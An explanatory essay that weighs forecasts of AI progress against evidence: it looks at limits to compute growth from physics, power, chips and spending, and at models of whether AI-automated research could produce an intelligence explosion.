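Timing also distorts the record. If someone predicts a milestone for 2050 and it arrives early, the mistake is visible at once, but if it is late, the mistake is not visible until 2050 has passed. In a survey from 2016, underestimates of computers therefore show up first. A fairer test would use only the 20 of its 32 tasks that researchers expected computers to do within ten years, because errors in either direction are now visible for those. Tournaments with fixed closing dates avoid this problem, so the Forecasting Research Institute's 38 questions are stronger evidence than a much longer list of quotations.

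The choice of period also matters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd's own forecasts were also too low, by his account. The comparison is careful, but it covers a period in which progress sped up, and the same exercise for 1965 to 1985 would have favoured the sceptics.

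### Forecasts still open in late 2026

Even people who follow AI closely find it hard to predict how fast it will progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast, although most people's forecasts in that period were too slow. According to Observer, the project moved its forecast for human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032.

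Two months later the forecast changed direction, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

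Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, with AI causing about 80% of the speedup. From this they calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that figure by November. They then extended several trends, most of which reach an AI researcher of that quality between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One trend uses employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues concede that these reports may be too optimistic, and the METR trial is a good reason to agree. METR's estimate also has a wide range, so the speedup could be much smaller.

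The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, and Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think it could arrive as early as 2027. Groups that follow one another's work and rely on the same METR estimate don't make independent forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagrees with Lifland and colleagues by decades. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert put the most likely date around 2050 and, assuming it happens at all, gave only a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. If AI outperforms top experts at virtually every task before 2028, the panel will have made a much larger error than it did about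 the Mathematical Olympiad. If it does not, that will be only weak evidence against Lifland and colleagues, who gave it roughly even odds.

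## Whether the gains can continue

Most forecasts that expect very capable AI soon extend past growth into the future. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Effective compute has grown enormously for decades.
2. AI becomes more capable as effective compute grows.
3. The sources of that growth will last.
4. AI will therefore keep becoming more capable.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the combined computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Better methods have also multiplied what each chip achieves.

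Premise 2 has also held so far, but capability can keep its present pace only if computing keeps multiplying at about its present rate. According to Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That growth adds about 0.27 a year on the scale that combines many benchmarks. If computing grew 1.5-fold a year instead, capability would still rise, but by only 0.07 a year, about a quarter as much.

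Nobody can be sure the relationship will hold beyond the range researchers measured. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, extrapolated progress only on tasks where models were already improving. It gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task where they weren't. Models were proving such theorems in large numbers about a year later, so in that case extrapolating from existing progress was too cautious.

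Most of the disagreement is about premise 3.

### Gains that come once and gains that renew

Rewriting slow code can't make it run faster than the machine's peak speed, and better algorithms can't go below the minimum number of steps the problem requires. Several sources of growth in AI computing also run out.

Longer training runs are one source of growth in training compute that may not last. Heffernan reports Epoch AI's breakdown of that growth since 2018: 1.7-fold a year from using more chips, 1.5-fold from longer runs and 1.4-fold from faster chips. Together they make about 3.6-fold a year, or 2.4-fold without longer runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days in 2024. Epoch AI doubts that runs will exceed a year, because a company that trains for that long misses the better methods found in the meantime. A one-year limit would leave at most a fivefold gain from longer runs.

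Another limit is the share of the world's AI chips that a single training run uses. *AI in 2030* puts this share at about 2.5%, so it can rise at most 40-fold. The report projects that the largest runs will grow four- to fivefold a year while the stock of chips grows 2.3-fold. If both trends continued, one run would need every AI chip in the world after about five and a half years.

Chip designers can also make some gains only once. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures how many requests from AI agents the world's chips could serve at the same time. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because Nvidia's newest chips suit this work much better. But *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Epoch AI expects slower growth. Epoch estimates that the step from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 gave eight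 times the capacity per chip, and that the next step will give about 2.2 times.

| Source of growth | Recent size | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting slow code | up to 50,000-fold for one program | the machine's peak speed |
| Numbers with fewer digits | about 2-fold, from 16 bits to 8 | numbers of one bit |
| Longer training runs | 1.5-fold a year | runs of about a year |
| A larger share of all chips for one run | about 2-fold a year | the whole stock, 40 times the 2025 share |
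| Growth in spending | 1.8-fold in the past year | income and lenders |
| Faster chips | 1.4-fold a year | energy per operation |
| Better training methods | estimates from 1.9-fold to 60-fold a year | unknown |

Only the last two rows describe kinds of gains that engineers and researchers can keep producing. Nobody has proved a lower bound on the computing needed to train a model to a given ability, so the remaining gains from better training methods could be small or enormous.

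Still, growth could continue even if each gain can be made only once. When clock speeds stalled, chip makers turned to more cores, then to specialised circuits and numbers stored in fewer bits. Each of these sources of improvement runs out, but so far another has replaced it. That history is the best reason to accept premise 3, though it doesn't guarantee that the next replacement will arrive in time.

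### Landauer's bound

Physics limits how much computing a machine can do per joule of energy. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held. The reset reduces two possible states to one, so the cell's entropy, which measures the number of possible states on a logarithmic scale, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit.

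This is Landauer's bound, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules for a slightly cooler room.

Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts for its 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. To compare this with the bound, we have to assume how many bits an operation erases. An operation that replaces two 16-bit numbers with one 16-bit result erases at least 16 bits. A real circuit also erases its intermediate results. The simplest 16-bit multiplier has about 1,400 logic gates, each of which overwrites its previous output, so 1,000 bits per operation is a reasonable round estimate.

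| Bits erased per operation | Least possible energy (joules) | H100's energy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 15 million |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 250,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 25,000 |

Ordinary chips can't close most of this gap. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient CMOS, the standard chip technology, could become. A transistor that held its bit with the least possible energy would often flip by accident because of heat. Reliable switching takes perhaps 10 to 100 times more energy, and they allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They assume that one operation on 4-bit numbers takes 30 to 3,000 switches. Switching energy alone gives a middle estimate of 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

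Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, probably more than they use on the transistors. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed in one or two decades. Spacing the wires further apart would lower it, but signals would have to travel further, and at the H100's clock speed even light covers only 16 centimetres per clock cycle. Including wires and leakage lowers the estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of current chips.

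The estimate is meant to be right only to within a factor of ten. The paper omits the factor ln 2 from Landauer's bound, which it gives as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but the error is small compared with the other uncertainties. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of the chips used for AI rose about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years, so ordinary chips would not reach the estimated physical limit until the 2040s.

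Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so computers could also get around it by using steps that erase nothing. For example, a gate that turns the bits a and b into a and "a differs from b" loses no information, because you can recover b from the result. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* describes how to design programs for machines that use such reversible steps. Ho and colleagues leave these machines out because they would require a complete redesign of chips.

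### Power, chips, data and delay

Energy per operation doesn't limit how many chips people build, so the nearer limits are industrial. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Supply available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
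| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100s or equivalent | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row concerns the minimum time that training takes. To learn from a batch of text, a network passes signals through its layers in order and then back, which takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. A company can put more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text teaches the network little. Larger networks train on more text, so they need more batches in sequence, and the minimum times add up.

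Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit. Training Llama 3.1 405B used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger and, if nothing else changed, would need 5,000 times the power. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut that fourfold, 8-bit numbers twofold and longer runs threefold, a combined factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts, more than any single industrial site had ever drawn.

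Shorter number formats and longer training runs together account for a factor of 6 within that factor of 24, and neither gain can continue for long. After 2030, power would therefore have to grow considerably faster than before to sustain the same growth in computing.

*AI in 2030*, a later update commissioned by Google DeepMind, reaches much the same conclusion. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the computing power of the largest in 2025, and finds no single compelling reason for growth to stop sooner. It lists the most likely causes of a break in the trend as a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and large-scale automation of AI research, which could speed up growth.

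Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as equivalent to 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. At a third of peak speed, that many chips perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time would take six more doublings, or 42 months at the recent pace, which would be January 2030.

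But the next larger site on Epoch AI's list, with the equivalent of 2 million H100s, is due only in October 2027, and the largest planned for January 2028 has 3.7 million. From Colossus 2 to that site, capacity doubles about every ten months. These construction plans point to slower growth than the trend, although companies may announce other sites for 2028, and a training run can use several sites or last longer than 100 days.

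Growth in the supply of new chips has already slowed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of its findings, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. The stock of chips can't keep growing 3.3-fold a year for long if yearly additions grow only 2.5-fold.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing, so they could also get more by taking a larger share from other users.

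Companies also don't always train models at the largest feasible scale. On Epoch AI's trend of fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs of 2026 should take around 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but most Claude models of that year took less than 10²⁶. Those models still improved quickly, so training runs smaller than the trend predicts would not by themselves refute premise 3.

### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is 84% more than a year earlier, and the companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres.

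Spending cannot grow 84% a year for long. At that rate, the four companies would be spending about $8.4 trillion a year by 2030, roughly a quarter of what the whole American economy now produces. Microsoft still had cash to spare when the companies last published their results, but the others are already running short of their own money. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, the cash left after such investments, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. The market value of the four companies fell by nearly $900 billion after the results came out.

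Companies are already borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Even then, spending growth would fall from 84% to about 60%, if the estimate covers the same companies.

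Computing would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. Heffernan cites an estimate that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. If spending grew only as fast as the revenue of the big technology companies, which LaC News24 puts at 20.5% over the past year, the computing they buy would grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold now. Because capability rises with the logarithm of computing, the yearly gain from added computing would fall to a little under 60% of its present size.

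*Slowdown After 2028* predicts a sharper slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. This is roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing and only cheaper chips added compute, since the 49% a year they provide is a quarter of fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale. Natural text would run out at about the same time, and the essay suggests that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. If so, AI could stay short of decisive abilities for decades. The large gains from later training, such as o3's over GPT-4o, are evidence against this view of reinforcement learning. The argument about spending is harder to rebut, unless AI earns enough to pay for its own growth.

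### Returns to research

Methods and chips improve because people work on them, and the work has become harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares the growth in transistors per chip with the research effort behind it, measured as the industry's research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts grew steadily at about 35% a year, but the research effort needed to sustain that growth rose 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year.

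Transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so more research still brought large gains even as ideas became harder to find. A pessimist can still conclude from the same figures that Moore's law would have faded long ago if the research force had not doubled every ten years, and that no research force can keep doubling forever.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers what would happen if AI supplied the effort, and asks whether intelligence invested in building better AI produces more intelligence than was put in. He compares the problem to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes.

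He sketches three answers. If returns are logarithmic, a mind that does 1,000 units of work on itself gains about 10 (using base 2), and a second round with 1,010 units gains hardly any more, so progress fizzles out. If AI only adds to an economy that already reinvests its gains, growth quickens gradually. He himself thinks AI could grow explosively, because it could improve its own hardware and algorithms, which humans have never been able to do with their brains. He argues that larger gains in intelligence did not take exponentially more selection during evolution, but he calls his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified".

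In his explosive scenario, an AI rewrites its own software or obtains more machines, and by the time these easy one-time gains run out, it is clever enough to find others. One-time gains could therefore matter a great deal if they carried AI past a threshold where it could keep finding new improvements. Whether such a threshold exists is unknown.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. The outcome depends on a quantity that data can help estimate, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. If r is 2, the next doubling of efficiency needs 1.41 times as much total research, and if r is 0.5, it needs four times as much. Each time efficiency doubles,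 the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Months for the first four doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | progress slows |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | progress stays steady |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | progress speeds up |

With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point as software approaches its limits. The scenario only needs r to stay above 1 for long enough to matter. Eth and Davidson think evidence on past progress in AI algorithms makes an r above 1 plausible, but the evidence is weak because both the pace of that progress and the effort behind it are uncertain. For transistors, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5, but a new chip design adds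 no computing power until a factory makes the chips, so that loop would run far more slowly.

### Whether AI researchers would run out of chips

AI research requires experiments, and experiments need computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, having a hundred times as many AI researchers may only mean longer waits for the same machines. Eth and Davidson take this objection seriously but think researchers could work around it, for instance by running smaller experiments.

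Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, research needs researchers and computing power in fixed proportions, and if it is large, more of either can make up for a lack of the other. The table shows how much research output would rise if the number of researchers grew and computing power did not, assuming both mattered equally to begin with.

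| σ | 100 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 330 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits output however many researchers there are. If it is above 1, adding researchers can raise output without limit, and the feedback that Eth and Davidson describe can start.

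Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the staff and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Treating all research computing alike, they found a σ of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. They then measured computing by how many experiments it could run at the size of the leading models of the day. Those models grew so fast that companies could run fewer and fewer such experiments. This gave a σ of about 0, which would make chips a hard limit. Four companies over ten years provide little data, and no company's ratio of researchers to chips changed by anything like a hundredfold.

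Their paper is often the best argument for a computing bottleneck, but it also contains an estimate that suggests otherwise. Whether computing is a bottleneck depends on whether useful discoveries need experiments at the largest scale. The training records partly support both sides, because small tests understate the transformer's advantage but were enough to discover Muon.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that σ is well above 0 in practice. The estimate can't show what would happen once AI did nearly all the research, because Anthropic's computing also grew. Epoch AI reports that the company's spending on computing has been quadrupling each year.

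### Organisations and the pace of effects

Even if AI's capability keeps rising, its effects may not keep up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to go on improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capability, will limit how fast society changes. For example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster without making it less safe. *AI in 2030*, which is far more optimistic about scaling, also notes that any drug approved through trials by 2030 would already have been in development in 2025.

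*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives evidence that adoption can lag decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The example shows how much test results can differ from performance in use, though the tool was simple compared with the models of 2026.

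Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that measurements of automated AI research show what forecasters think they show. Most of these tests use tasks whose success is easy to check, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. In their own trial, leading AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This fits the pattern of AI succeeding early in mathematics but not in messier work. AI could still speed up research a good deal while people choose the problems, and the 2026 rejections don't show when reviewers will first accept an AI-written paper. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trial with newer models.

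Critics reply that the dispute depends on how capable AI becomes. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that if AI comes to do everything a person can do, and better, then almost by definition no jobs will be left. He has heard no reason why AI should stop short of that, because companies can pay people to record any task and train on the recordings. This is a fair challenge to anyone who argues that AI will always lack some human abilities. But it concerns where AI ends up and doesn't address Kapoor and colleagues' point about speed, since even a machine that could run a clinical trial perfectly would have to wait for the patients' results.

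*AI is not normal technology* accepts the points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but objects that they are used to make AI's impact look smaller than it is. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) holds that the "normal technology" framework is right unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He adds that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Given that exception, the disagreement again depends on the values of r and σ, which nobody knows well.

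Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who think AI is a normal technology look at markets, while people who expect upheaval look at capability curves. The market evidence was mixed in late 2026. Investors punished the companies that spent most, but Microsoft's cloud business grew 48% in a year and Amazon's grew 39%.

Customers' willingness to pay also bears on premise 3, because from now on their money, or loans secured against it, has to buy most of the chips. If organisations took decades to make good use of AI, revenue would lag, spending would stall and capability would rise more slowly too. So far the leading AI companies' revenue has exceeded the forecasts. But organisations can buy AI long before they reorganise their work around it, so revenue doesn't show how many have reorganised.
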